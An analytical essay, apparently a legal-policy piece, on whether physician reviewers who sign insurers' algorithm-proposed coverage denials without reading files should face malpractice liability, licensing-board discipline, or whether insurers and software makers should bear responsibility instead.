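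According to Paterick, courts would probably judge a review company's procedures by what similar companies do. If every large insurer used doctors who signed without reading, that test would excuse all of them. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 14* (2003), a bill on HMO liability, addressed this problem by requiring an HMO's decisions to meet the higher of two standards, that of other HMOs or that of the medical community. Under such a rule, a heavy caseload like the one Kaufman described would not excuse a careless review.

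### Whether the denial caused the harm

Wickline went home on January 21. Over the following days, her right leg became painful and turned white, then gray, then blue. She returned to the hospital on January 30 with a clot and an infected graft, and Polonsky amputated the leg, first below the knee and then above it. He testified that if she had stayed the full eight days, he would have seen the change in color, removed the clot and saved the leg. Leonard Kovner, another of her surgeons, testified that the discharge had not contributed to the loss. The jury awarded her $500,000.

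The California Court of Appeal reversed the verdict. It reasoned that Wickline's own doctors had decided to discharge her, that every medical witness considered the decision acceptable, and that none of her doctors had asked Medi-Cal for more time, although they knew they could. A doctor who disagrees with a payer but complies without protest, the judges wrote, cannot use the payer as a "liability scapegoat." They added that payers can be liable for "defects in the design or implementation" of cost controls, for example when they arbitrarily ignore appeals. Wickline sued the state, not Glassman, so the court did not decide when a reviewer is personally liable.

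Four years later, in *Wilson v. Blue Cross of So. California* (1990), the same division of the California Court of Appeal retreated from part of that reasoning. Howard Wilson Jr. had entered a Los Angeles hospital in March 1983 with major depression, drug dependency and anorexia. His doctor, Warren Taff, planned three to four weeks of treatment. After ten days, Western Medical, a review company working for Blue Cross, decided that a longer stay was not justified. His family could not afford to pay, so the hospital discharged him, and he killed himself on March 31.

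Wilson's parents sued the insurers, as well as Western Medical and its physician reviewer, John Wasserman. The trial judge relied on *Wickline* and ended the case without a trial. The California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. It said *Wickline*'s language putting sole responsibility on the treating doctor was overbroad and unnecessary to that decision. The proper question was whether the refusal to pay had been a "substantial factor" in Wilson's death, and a jury could find that it had. The evidence indicated that Wilson left only because payment had stopped, and Taff thought he would probably have lived if he had completed the treatment.

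Western Medical pointed out that Taff had not asked it to reconsider. The judges replied that nobody had shown that such a request would have succeeded. In a footnote, they said their reasons applied equally to Wasserman, so *Wilson* is the most useful of these cases for a patient suing an individual reviewer. But the ruling only allowed the claims to continue and found nobody liable. It also depended partly on Wilson's policy, which let his own doctor decide whether he needed to be in the hospital. On the evidence at that stage, the policy did not provide for outside review during a stay.

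Under the substantial-factor test, a jury can hold both the reviewer and the treating clinician responsible. Paterick notes that a treating doctor who appeals forcefully creates evidence that the treatment was necessary, and the patient can use that evidence against the doctor if the appeal fails and the doctor then withholds the care.

A patient who alleges rubber-stamp review has another problem proving causation, because a reviewer who read the file might have denied the request anyway, as the second Cigna doctor apparently did with Nick van Terheyden's blood test. If a proper review would have led to the same lawful denial, the failure to read the file did not cause the patient's injury. A careless but correct denial is therefore generally not malpractice, though it may be grounds for discipline or a penalty against the insurer. Paterick warns that a company that ignores its own procedures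 risks liability whether or not the decision was right, but a patient suing for negligence would still have to show that the lapse caused an injury.

King's case shows how narrow that defense can be. A psychiatrist at CompPartners reviewed the prescription three months after Sharma and also found it medically unnecessary. Even if both reviewers were right that King should not have been on Klonopin long term, stopping the drug overnight could still have been negligent. The seizures would then have resulted from the careless way it was stopped.

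### What injury followed

As the *Wickline* judges noted, the stakes are much higher when review comes before care than when it comes after. In the California cases, reviewers refused to extend care already under way. One patient later had an amputation, another died by suicide and a third had a series of seizures.

Most PxDx denials would therefore make poor malpractice cases, even with strong evidence of rubber-stamping. No lawyer working for a share of the winnings would take a case over van Terheyden's $350 bill alone, and an unpaid bill usually belongs in a contract claim. A careless denial of chemotherapy would be much easier to pursue as malpractice than 300,000 careless denials of small bills.

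### Six ways to establish liability

Courts and legislatures could make these claims easier to bring in several ways. Most would settle only one or two elements of a claim, and plaintiffs would still have to prove causation under all of them.

| Option | What it would settle | What the patient would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Courts recognize a duty | Duty | Breach, causation, injury |
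| A statute defines a denial as the practice of medicine | Much of the dispute over duty | Breach, causation, injury |
| A statute creates a right to sue | Duty and who can be sued | Breach, causation, injury |
| Courts treat breach of a human-review law as proof of negligence | Breach, and in some courts duty | Causation, injury |
| Courts presume breach if logs show an unopened file | Breach, unless the reviewer rebuts it | Duty, causation, injury |
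| The employer answers for the reviewer's negligence | Who can pay | The whole case against the reviewer |

Courts can recognize a reviewer's duty to the patient without new legislation and fit that duty to the facts, as the Court of Appeal tried to do for King. But this approach is slow, and the results differ from state to state. Four decades after *Wickline*, California's highest court has still not decided whether the duty exists.

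Legislators have tried to settle the point by definition. As filed, the Florida Senate's *Senate Bill 0162* (2000) expanded the definition of practicing medicine to include denying a treatment plan, "including judgments of medical necessity." It excluded coverage decisions that involve no medical judgment. Another clause made every medical-necessity denial by an HMO the practice of medicine by its medical director, who had to sign it and record the reasons. Without that clause, the exclusion could have protected the worst reviewers, since a doctor who signs without thinking arguably exercises no judgment.

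A broad definition of practicing medicine might also have made it a felony for an unlicensed employee to deny care on medical grounds, because Florida already punished unlicensed practice with up to five years in prison. According to the Florida Senate's *Senate Staff Analysis and Economic Impact Statement* (2000), a committee replaced the definition with a rule allowing medical boards to discipline doctors for denials that a "reasonably prudent similar physician" would not find acceptable. That rule set a professional standard for reviewers but gave injured patients no right to damages.

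The wording of such a definition can determine whether it covers rubber-stamp review. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 967* (1999), as introduced, counted doctors as practicing medicine if they determined medical necessity "based on clinical information." A reviewer who had looked at no clinical information could claim the definition didn't apply. The 2003 Minnesota bill instead covered anyone who "reviews a determination not to certify" care for clinical reasons, which fits a doctor who signs someone else's proposed denial.

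That later Minnesota bill, the most complete model of the group, would also have created a right to sue. It would have made the medical director personally liable for harm caused by a failure to use ordinary care, defined as the care of a prudent person in the same profession and specialty. The HMO would have been liable for harmful decisions by employees and agents under its control, and it could not have defended itself by arguing that it does not practice medicine. Because the director was responsible for all of the HMO's treatment decisions, a patient could have tried to sue a director who had never seen the case.

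In 1997, Texas passed a law that allowed suits against HMOs for negligent benefit decisions, though ERISA later kept many patients from using it. Psychiatric Times reported soon afterward that managed care companies were rushing to embrace external review, which they had once scorned, in the hope of stopping similar laws. The threat of lawsuits seems to have changed the companies' behavior, although external review does not make the first review more careful.

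Moffit (2001), in *Suing the Chart*, warned that a right to sue health plans could hurt treating doctors. Moffit expected Congress to cap the damages patients could recover from plans in the "patients' bill of rights" it was then considering, and argued that this would increase doctors' malpractice exposure. A legislature could reduce that risk by applying the same cap to every defendant or by limiting each defendant's payment to its share of the fault.

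Laws that require human review offer another route. Courts in many states treat the violation of a safety statute as proof, or at least evidence, of negligence if the legislature meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes a 2025 Texas law that forbids insurers and their agents from using AI to make a denial "wholly or partly." A patient could argue that a doctor who signed whatever the software proposed had helped the insurer break that law.

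The argument has two weak points. Such laws usually address the insurer, so a reviewer can reply that only the company broke them. Judges may also decide that the legislature wanted regulators, not private plaintiffs, to enforce the law. In *King*, the California Supreme Court pointed to the safeguards already in the review statute, including penalties and professional discipline, when it rejected the family's claims. That reasoning depended heavily on the workers' compensation bargain, but insurers would try to extend it.

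A presumption based on computer logs would directly address rubber-stamping. If the log showed that the reviewer never opened the patient's file, the court would presume breach, and the reviewer would have to explain. A good explanation might be that the policy excluded the service for every patient. The presumption would help patients because the insurer has the records and the patient has almost none. But a log shows only that somebody opened a file, and Cigna reviewers who practiced "click and close" could easily have opened files without reading them. The rule would also need to cover missing logs, or insurers would have a reason to stop keeping them.

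Employer liability adds a defendant with money. Under ordinary tort law, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The patient still has to prove that the reviewer was negligent. Companies are often not liable for an independent contractor's mistakes, but the Minnesota bill avoided this problem by covering any agent or representative whom the HMO had the right to influence or control.

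### How many lawsuits a reviewer would face

Supporters hope that the prospect of a lawsuit would make reviewers read the files. In *King*, the justices called it "undoubtedly true" that more remedies would give reviewers a greater incentive to be careful. Wenstrup writes that, in his own experience, insurers' doctors frequently reversed denials when he pressed them to accept medical responsibility, and that one insurer approved his plan the day after he said he hoped the call was being recorded. The insurers may have had other reasons to give in to a persistent doctor. The strength of the incentive would depend mainly on how often injured patients sue.

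Suppose a reviewer handles 10,000 requests a year and wrongly denies 5% of them, or 500. If 2% of those 500 patients, or 10 people, suffer serious harm, and 1 in 20 of them sues, the reviewer faces one suit every two years on average.

These rates are all assumptions, but they are not absurd. A Cigna doctor working at the company's four-minute pace would have handled 10,000 prior authorizations in a little over four months. If a reviewer denied about 40% of requests, and 13% of those denials were wrong, as federal inspectors found in Medicare Advantage, the reviewer would wrongly deny about 5% of all requests. The other two rates are guesses, and they affect the result just as much.

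| Hypothetical change to the example | Wrongly denied | Seriously harmed | Suits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 500 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1% of requests wrongly denied | 100 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 10% of wrongly denied patients seriously harmed | 500 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% of wrongly denied patients seriously harmed | 500 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 1 in 5 harmed patients sues | 500 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 harmed patients sues | 500 | 10 | 0.1 |

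A reviewer who cuts off hospital stays might face five suits every two years, as in the third row, while one who rejects small bills for completed tests might face one suit in 40 years, as in the fourth. Liability would deter the first reviewer far more than the second, even if both were equally careless.

Half a suit a year would frighten most doctors, since it adds up to ten over a 20-year career, but it might not persuade an insurer to give reviewers more time. If a reviewer now spends four minutes on each request, and spending eight would halve the wrong denials, the extra time would come to about 667 hours a year, or $100,000 at $150 an hour. It would prevent five serious injuries but only a quarter of a lawsuit. The insurer would save money only if the average suit, including those it won, cost it more than $400,000, even before counting the 250 treatments it had been wrongly refusing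 and would now have to pay for.

The same extra reading costs $20,000 per serious injury prevented, not counting the cost of the care. In this example, an insurer could reasonably decide that careful review costs it more than it saves, even though the review would be well worth its cost to everyone combined. If 1 in 5 injured patients sued, the extra reading would pay for itself once the average suit cost the insurer $100,000. The AMA's proposal to disclose reviewers' names could increase the share who sue by making it easier to do so.

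### Who pays when the employer covers the reviewer

A reviewer who is found liable may pay nothing. Paterick says that employees and consultants of a review company can be liable for wrongs they took part in, but that they are protected by insurance and a right to indemnity, meaning the company reimburses them. With full indemnity, the doctor's personal liability becomes a business expense for the insurer.

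That weakens the deterrent to the individual doctor but may do more good by putting the cost on the company. Debby Day could refuse to work faster at Cigna, at the risk of her job, but she could not change the four-minute standard, as a company paying for the resulting lawsuits could. Even an indemnified doctor would have to answer questions under oath about how they did the review, as Aetna's Jay Iinuma did, and might hesitate to sign another file without reading it.

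Contractors can face much greater financial risk. Paterick points out that a doctor's own malpractice insurance may not cover work for a review company, and that the company's policy probably does not cover independent contractors and may exclude claims over medical services. Without an indemnity agreement, a part-time reviewer could owe the full judgment for following a process someone else designed. The patient might also collect little, because few doctors could pay a large judgment themselves.

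A legislature could forbid full indemnity and make reviewers pay a fixed share of the damages, perhaps only when they had not opened the file. That would keep some personal deterrent for the clearest cases without bankrupting a doctor over an honest mistake. It would also give careful doctors a reason to avoid the job unless insurers allowed them enough time.

The AMA may struggle to reconcile this kind of liability with its other demands. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. A reviewer misled by an insurer's software could ask for the same protection. The AMA could answer that a treating doctor uses software as one aid among several, while the reviewer's whole job is to check the proposed denial. A shield law would have to make that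 distinction explicitly, or it could protect the reviewers the AMA wants to hold liable.

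## The case for discipline by medical licensing boards

A licensing board can discipline a clinician for careless denials without proof that anyone was hurt, which a malpractice case requires. The Missouri law at issue in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Albanna v. State Bd. Regis. Healing Arts* (2009) covers conduct that "is or might be harmful or dangerous" to a patient, as well as "incompetency, gross negligence or repeated negligence." New York's law also covers negligence on more than one occasion, according to Francis Serbaroli's FindLaw article. A reviewer who signs hundreds of denials without reading them could fit that description even if most of the denials were correct.

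Employers also can't shield reviewers from board discipline as easily as from damages. An insurer can pay a reviewer's damages, but a doctor whose license is suspended cannot sign denials where the law requires a licensed reviewer.

### How a complaint proceeds

Most cases start with a complaint, although a board can also act on its own. Under the Government of the District of Columbia's *District of Columbia Municipal Regulations* (2007), a board must request an investigation when the alleged facts, if proven, would justify discipline. In the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), Arizona's board sent the doctor a copy of the complaint and asked for a response, and it had the power to subpoena records and hold an interview. If the problem did not merit direct action against the license, the board could dismiss the complaint, issue a reprimand or send a letter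 of concern, which is a public warning that does not count as discipline.

Boards can restrict or suspend a license without revoking it. Massachusetts's public list, *Disciplinary and Other Board Actions*, includes suspensions, a reprimand and fines of $2,500 from March and April 2026.

Boards may need stronger evidence than a malpractice plaintiff does. Around 2022, the Medical Board of California complained that having to obtain "clear and convincing proof to a reasonable certainty" put it at a disadvantage to other states' boards. A patient suing for malpractice only has to show that negligence was more likely than not.

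### The refused gallbladder surgery

*Murphy* was apparently the first case to test a board's power over an insurer's reviewer. On December 29, 1992, John Murphy, the medical director of Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona, refused to authorize gallbladder surgery for a patient the court called S.B. He had records from her surgeon, David Johnson, and her referring doctor, and had spoken to both by phone. Her blood tests and temperature were normal, an ultrasound showed no gallstones, and her history included similar complaints attributed to an irritable colon. Murphy concluded the surgery was not medically necessary.

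He offered to have an outside specialist review the case at Blue Cross's expense, but S.B. and Johnson declined. Johnson operated anyway. The pathology reports supported his decision, and Blue Cross paid.

S.B. complained to the state insurance department, which found no violation. Johnson complained to the Board of Medical Examiners, accusing Murphy of unprofessional conduct and medical incompetence. Johnson said the denial had made S.B. question his judgment and waver about having the operation. Murphy replied that he was not practicing medicine, but explained his decision "as a courtesy." The board also subpoenaed documents on 20 of Murphy's other denials, and Blue Cross objected. In July 1994, the board voted to send Murphy a letter of concern about "an inappropriate medical decision which could have caused harm to a patient."

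Murphy and Blue Cross sued, arguing that his decision affected only insurance benefits and that the insurance department alone could oversee it. The Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed, because S.B.'s doctors had diagnosed a condition and proposed a treatment, and Murphy had "substituted his medical judgment for theirs." Blue Cross's contract defined necessary care partly by "standards of good medical practice in Arizona," so applying it required a medical decision. The judges accepted that Murphy was not practicing medicine in the traditional sense, but held that the board could review his conduct "to the extent that he renders medical decisions." They added that patients could get relief from the insurance department only by showing that an insurer refused payment as a general business practice, which was little help to someone with one denial.

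Insurers warned the court that disgruntled patients and doctors would flood the board with complaints. The board answered that a denial often means the patient goes without treatment. The judges left that policy dispute to the legislature. In January 1998, the state's supreme court declined to hear the case.

*Reviewing the Reviewers*, an editorial in a psychiatric journal, overstates the result in describing the case as one in which Arizona "actually disciplined a medical director." By law, a letter of concern meant that the board did not have enough evidence for discipline, although it could use the letter against Murphy in a later case. The board also held the letter back during the litigation, which lasted more than three years.

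Murphy considered the records, called both doctors and gave reasons, so his review was not a rubber stamp. The board objected to his conclusion, not to a failure to examine the case.

### Prudential's reviewer in Missouri

In 1998, Duane Keller, a St. Louis dentist, diagnosed a jaw-joint disorder in a patient and recommended surgery. Rice (2002), in *When an HMO denial is practicing medicine*, reports that an oral surgery consultant for Prudential, the patient's HMO, found the documents insufficient to support the diagnosis. Based on this report, Prudential's medical director, Richard Fallon, a general surgeon, denied the operation as not medically necessary. Prudential approved it after the patient appealed and sent more information, but by then Keller had complained to the state licensing board. Fallon refused to obey the board's subpoena, and the dispute reached the state's highest court.

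In *State Board of Registration for the Healing Arts v. Fallon* (2001), the Missouri Supreme Court unanimously rejected three arguments against the subpoena, including that ERISA displaced the board's authority because the patient belonged to an employer's plan. The court said that examining a doctor's judgment would not change the plan's benefits or give the patient another way to claim them. It also said the patient could not sue Fallon for malpractice. For a patient in that position, a complaint to the board may be the only way to hold the reviewer personally accountable.

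The second argument was that Missouri had put its insurance department in charge of utilization review. The court held that the department oversees insurers' administrative decisions but has no authority over doctors' medical judgments.

Fallon also argued that he had only made an initial decision about benefits. The court said that Prudential made an administrative choice when it agreed to cover this kind of surgery only if a medical director found it necessary, but that Fallon made "a purely medical decision" when he found that this patient did not need it.

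The US Supreme Court declined to hear Prudential's appeal. Fallon had retired soon after the lower court's ruling and had not renewed his license. Rice found it unclear whether the board would continue. The ruling required Fallon to answer the board's questions but did not establish that he had done anything wrong.

### When a medical director is not practicing medicine

Other courts have defined the practice of medicine more narrowly. According to the AMA's 1999 background report, some courts include any action that touches on a physician's expertise, while others include only diagnosis, treatment and care. The report contrasts *Murphy* with the District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *Morris v. District of Columbia Board of Medicine* (1997), decided three months later.

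Gregory Morris, the medical director of the Blue Cross plan in Washington, held licenses in Georgia, Maryland and Virginia when he applied for one in the District in 1993. The District's board concluded that he had already been practicing there without a license for three years. It offered to license him if he paid a fine of $3,600, or $100 for each month. He refused, and the board rejected his application.

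Morris managed appeals over claims for care patients had already received. Panels of outside doctors recommended whether Blue Cross should pay, and he passed on their conclusions in letters he signed as an M.D. He testified that he had no vote and could not send a recommendation back. The board argued that he had "treated" patients because coverage decisions influence their care. The judges replied that this definition would make much of the health insurance business the practice of medicine.

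The board also argued that a doctor who uses medical training to question other doctors' decisions is making diagnoses, and the court found this argument more plausible. It had earlier upheld discipline of an expert witness on similar grounds, because the witness had analyzed the cause of a patient's death. Morris conceded that he would have been practicing medicine if he had a voice in the panels' recommendations, but the court found no substantial evidence that he had one.

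The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because Murphy decided a patient's case and Morris did not. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals said boards must look at what an administrator does, not at the job title. It left open whether an insurer's doctor who regularly questions treatment decisions is practicing medicine.

A reviewer who signs a program's denials without reading them could try to use both lines of cases. Like Morris, the reviewer passes on a conclusion that came from elsewhere. The Missouri judges also stressed that Fallon "did not simply look to a predetermined list of covered procedures," and Cigna's PxDx uses roughly that kind of list to flag claims. This argument would give a board less power over a denial when the reviewer gave it less thought.

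But Morris was relaying licensed doctors' judgments, which he could not change. A reviewer can reject the software's proposal, and is often the only licensed person whose judgment supports the denial. The denial letter may also tell the patient that a doctor found the care medically unnecessary. If no doctor considered whether the care was necessary, a board might have a better case for dishonesty than for poor medicine. Boards already punish dishonest paperwork. ProPublica reported that New Jersey's board reprimanded an obstetrician in 2013 for altering patient records.

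### What the profession expects of reviewers

States would avoid much of this argument if they defined the practice of medicine more clearly. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the boards' national organization, has recommended that the definition include "rendering a determination of medical necessity," according to the AMA's background report. Under that wording, a doctor who signs the determination has made it, whether or not they read the file.

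Under the AMA's ethics code, medical directors should apply a plan's rules evenly, check that its decision-making is objective, flexible and consistent, and put patients' interests ahead of their own financial ones. According to the background report, they must consider everyone the plan covers, so they don't owe each patient the single-minded advocacy of a treating doctor. But the report also requires them to "assess the clinical indications for the treatment" and make a medical judgment, even when they are only recommending payment. A reviewer who signs a denial without examining the case does not meet that requirement.

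The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds physicians responsible for how they use AI. Under this guidance, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why, and following it without a rationale "may not be within the standard of care," even if the outcome is good. The guidance also treats "failure to apply human judgement to any output of AI" as a violation of a physician's professional duties.

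That describes rubber-stamp review almost exactly, but FSMB was writing about patient care and did not discuss coverage denials, so a board would still have to decide that a reviewer's work falls under the same duties. Healthcare Brew's *Are doctors liable when AI makes a mistake?* points out that the guidance isn't binding. It also quotes researchers who call it "an immense, almost superhuman, burden" for physicians to judge when to trust AI. Their objection is strongest in hard cases, where a careful doctor cannot tell whether the software is right, and much weaker when a reviewer never opened the file.

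### Reviewers licensed in another state

A board can revoke only a license that it issued, and a national insurer's reviewer may never have been licensed in the patient's state. DePaolo (2013) reports that in 2013 California's board told a legislator that it considered utilization review to be practicing medicine and that working for an insurer did not protect a doctor from discipline. WorkCompCentral reported that a board official had compared out-of-state review to practicing without a license. But the board had no jurisdiction over reviewers outside California, according to a medical association statement quoted in *Medical Board decides it does have authority to discipline utilization review physicians* (2014).

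In 2011, Governor Jerry Brown vetoed a bill that would have required reviewers in workers' compensation cases to hold California licenses. A later bill, SB 636, proposed the same requirement for private employers' cases from January 2025, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024). The board's staff (2023) had recommended supporting SB 636 because reviewers should have "the same responsibilities and regulatory oversight" as others who treat Californians. An insurers' association and the state chamber of commerce opposed the bill.

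Individual reviewers in California's workers' compensation system did not need a state license, as a paper by the Medical Board of California (2013) noted, but the medical director in charge did. That director is "responsible for all decisions made in the utilization review process," according to the Medical Board of California (2015). The board can therefore investigate the director, who is not necessarily the person who signed the denial.

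The AMA would require medical directors to be licensed in every state where they make clinical decisions. *Reviewing the Reviewers* calls this impractical for doctors at national companies. Insurers could reduce the difficulty by sending each case to a reviewer licensed in the patient's state, but they would need enough reviewers in each state and specialty.

Texas doctors wanted utilization reviewers to be licensed in the state and clearly subject to discipline. Doug Curran, then president of the state medical association, told legislators that deciding whether a patient needs a recommended service is the practice of medicine. In *Utilization Reviews Should Be Done by Texas-Licensed Physicians*, Curran (2019) argued that reviewers should answer to the Texas Medical Board just as treating physicians do.

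Greg Bonnen, a physician and state representative, later proposed a more detailed system in *H.B. No. 4326* (Bonnen, 2023). The bill would have counted directing utilization review as practicing medicine. If a complaint to the board alleged that a physician had directed a review "in an arbitrary manner or without a medical basis," the board would have had to notify the physician and could have demanded documents. It could then have restricted, suspended or revoked the physician's license. If a patient died or suffered serious injury as a result of the review, the board could have suspended the license temporarily while it investigated. The board would have had to pause its inquiry if the state insurance commissioner opened a case about the same review.

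The word "arbitrary" would have helped the board discipline doctors for rubber-stamping, because a doctor can reach a denial arbitrarily even if it has a medical basis. But the bill covered the physician who "directed" the review, so a doctor who merely signed denials under someone else's direction could have argued that it didn't apply. The bill does not appear to have become law.

### Boards' record so far

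No medical board is publicly known to have disciplined a reviewer for approving an algorithm's denials. Some investigations may have stayed secret, as New York's do by law. California's board once tried to take away a utilization review physician's license in a matter connected to a case then before the state's supreme court, but the outcome is unclear.

Serbaroli predicted in 1998 that discipline would be rare. He wrote that proceedings are slow and that a reviewer's lapses would probably have to be numerous and serious enough to raise doubts about their basic competence. He also feared that frequent complaints would drive capable doctors out of the job. Batch denials weaken his point about the number of lapses, since the Cigna doctor who signed 121,000 denials in two months would have committed many if those reviews were careless. *Reviewing the Reviewers* proposes measuring how consistently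 reviewers decide cases and sending denials to independent organizations, with licensing sanctions as a last resort.

Insurers also hire doctors whom boards have already punished. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum checked the names of insurers' doctors against records in 17 states. They found 12 with several malpractice payments, a single payment above $1 million or a disciplinary record. One, who had worked for naviHealth, had settled with 11 former patients. The reporters had no complete list of insurers' doctors, so the 12 cases don't show how common such histories are. The cases also concern how these doctors treated patients, not how they reviewed coverage requests.

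A Colorado case shows that a sanction may not keep a doctor out of review work. Jon Erickson, an orthopedic surgeon, agreed with the state's board in 2017 never to perform orthopedic surgery again, after two faulty hip replacements. He kept his license and reviewed cases for Pinnacol Assurance, a workers' compensation insurer. There he recommended against shoulder surgery for Terrold Dance, an electrical worker with a torn rotator cuff. Dance's surgeon, Braden Jones, looked up Erickson's record and complained to Pinnacol, which approved the operation, and Dance regained full strength.

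Jones also complained to the board, asking why a doctor barred from these operations could rule on whether others should perform them. His complaint was still open when ProPublica published its article. Erickson defended his decision and called the complaint "a little bit overkill." Pinnacol said he was an independent contractor whom it no longer used. The board's agreement had restricted Erickson's surgery but apparently not his decisions for insurers. A board could prevent this by extending the restriction to utilization review.

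Jones investigated Erickson only after the denial. As ProPublica points out, patients can check a surgeon's record before an operation but typically don't learn who their reviewer is until they receive a denial. State screening does not necessarily help. Maryland, which certifies insurers' medical directors, approved the obstetrician whom New Jersey had reprimanded, even though her application disclosed six malpractice settlements.

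Some boards also struggle to handle ordinary complaints about patient care. Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton (2026), in *Underfunded Georgia medical board can't keep up on complaints against doctors*, ranked Georgia next to last among the states for serious discipline. A state audit had warned six years earlier that the board lacked the staff and money to do its job, and in 2026 the governor and legislature again largely ignored calls for a significant increase. Georgia's board took no public action against a doctor whose operation in the state left a 13-year-old boy disfigured, even though North Carolina's board condemned the operation. Such a board seems unlikely to spend much time on a complaint about a denied scan.

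Georgia is an extreme case, but even a well-funded board could not investigate every disputed denial. If one in 1,000 of Cigna's 300,000 PxDx denials had led to a complaint, state boards would have received 300 complaints about two months' work at one company. But many would have named the same few doctors. A board could subpoena a sample of one doctor's files, as Arizona's tried to do with 20 of Murphy's denials, along with records of how long the doctor spent on each. That would take far less work than deciding whether each patient needed the care, and it would address the more relevant question of whether the doctor had reviewed the cases at all.

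## The case for holding the insurer or the software maker responsible instead

Reviewers who sign denials without reading the files rarely choose the software, set the pace or keep the savings. Cigna chose the tests on the PxDx list and scored its doctors on volume, and CVS kept the savings from its denials. Senator Richard Blumenthal raised the possibility in *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC* (2025) that people handling prior authorization at UnitedHealthcare "may have been pressured to follow machine-generated recommendations." If so, a licensing board that suspended one of them would leave the replacement under the same pressure.

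Opponents of personal liability for clinicians conclude that it punishes the wrong party. They would rather pursue the insurer that designed the process or the company that built the software.

### The reviewer as a scapegoat

Elish (2019) gave this worry its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology, even if that person had little control over what happened.

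One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not display the water level directly. Misled by other readings, the operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but the plant's managers had tolerated a clogging problem for weeks and had workers cut corners on valve tests to save time and money.

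A reviewing doctor misled by an AI summary that omits a patient's fall is in a similar position. The patient's lawyer will find the doctor's signature long before the flaw in the summary.

*Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), argues that legislators often require a human decision-maker without saying what that person is for. It lists nine possible roles, including correcting the machine's errors, giving reasons for a decision, taking legal responsibility for it, slowing the process down, and serving as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in automated systems are there mainly for that last purpose. A state that requires a doctor's signature on denials presumably wants the doctor to correct errors, but a doctor with a few seconds for each case can only take the blame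 or serve as proof of a safeguard.

Blaming the operator may also leave a bad system running. In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. Its touch-screen navigation system had let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realizing it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. It decided to replace the touch screens only later, in response to surveys of its crews.

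One objection to shifting responsibility is that a doctor, unlike a helmsman confused by a screen, can refuse to sign. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human may fairly be responsible if that person has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Most reviewers have the power to reject a proposed denial, the training to judge it and some way to open the patient's file, but they often lack the time.

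A poorly designed system is a good excuse for missing something on page 212 of a chart, but a much weaker one for signing 50 denials in ten seconds. The operators at Three Mile Island did not know that their readings were misleading, whereas a doctor who signs a batch of denials knows that nobody has just read the files. States require a licensed professional because they expect that person to put the patient's interests above an employer's instructions, so the license would add nothing if following instructions were a complete defense.

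Debby Day's refusal to work at Cigna's pace may have protected the patients whose cases she handled, but it did not help those whose cases went to faster colleagues. The scapegoat argument therefore shows why it is not enough to punish reviewers who knowingly sign unread denials, but it does not excuse those reviewers.

### Bad faith and the unfair process

An insurer may already have to pay for an employee's malpractice, but only if the patient proves that the employee was negligent. A bad-faith claim concerns the insurer's own conduct. Courts developed it because ordinary contract law gives insurers little reason to pay promptly. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 claims of $10,000 each, and 20 of the patients sue and win. If the insurer owes each of them only the $10,000, it pays $200,000 instead of $1 million, apart from legal costs. Bad-faith damages are added to the unpaid benefit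 and are meant to make wrongful refusals unprofitable.

In *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (2026), Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that bad-faith law pays too little attention to how insurers reach their decisions. The paper distinguishes two kinds of bad faith. Substantive bad faith concerns the decision itself, and a common test is whether the insurer refused to pay although its obligation was not "fairly debatable." Many states also require proof that the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis for refusing, or recklessly ignored that possibility. Procedural bad faith concerns how the insurer handled the claim, and includes inadequate investigations and unfounded accusations. In one Connecticut case, a jury awarded a homeowner $1.5 million after Travelers accused him of trying to burn down his house, although a fire official had concluded that the fire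 was accidental.

In almost every state, a policyholder cannot win just by showing that the insurer handled the claim poorly. Most courts also require proof that the insurer should have paid. Some go further and treat a poor process only as evidence that the insurer knew its refusal was unreasonable. These rules make sense if the law's purpose is to stop insurers from keeping money they owe, because a careless investigation then does no relevant harm when the insurer owed nothing.

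If Gillen Washington's suit against Aetna had gone to trial in a state that follows the rule, a jury that accepted Aetna's argument about his missed blood tests would have had to reject his bad-faith claim, however little the medical director had read. A few states take a different view. In 1998, Washington State's highest court allowed policyholders to sue over a bad-faith investigation even if the insurer was right to deny coverage.

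Schwarcz thinks a fair process is part of what people buy when they buy insurance. The argument draws on research, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which finds that people care about being treated fairly whether or not they win. They want respect, neutrality, a chance to tell their side and a decision-maker whose motives they can trust. Schwarcz argues that an insurer withholds these things when it denies a claim that no person has seriously considered, even if the denial is correct.

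Other areas of law sometimes recognize this kind of injury. Schwarcz points to a 2018 case in which the US Supreme Court held that a mistake in calculating the advisory range for a prison sentence usually calls for correction, even though the judge may impose the same sentence again. The court also recognized that the range influences the judge's choice, much as a proposed denial influences a reviewer's.

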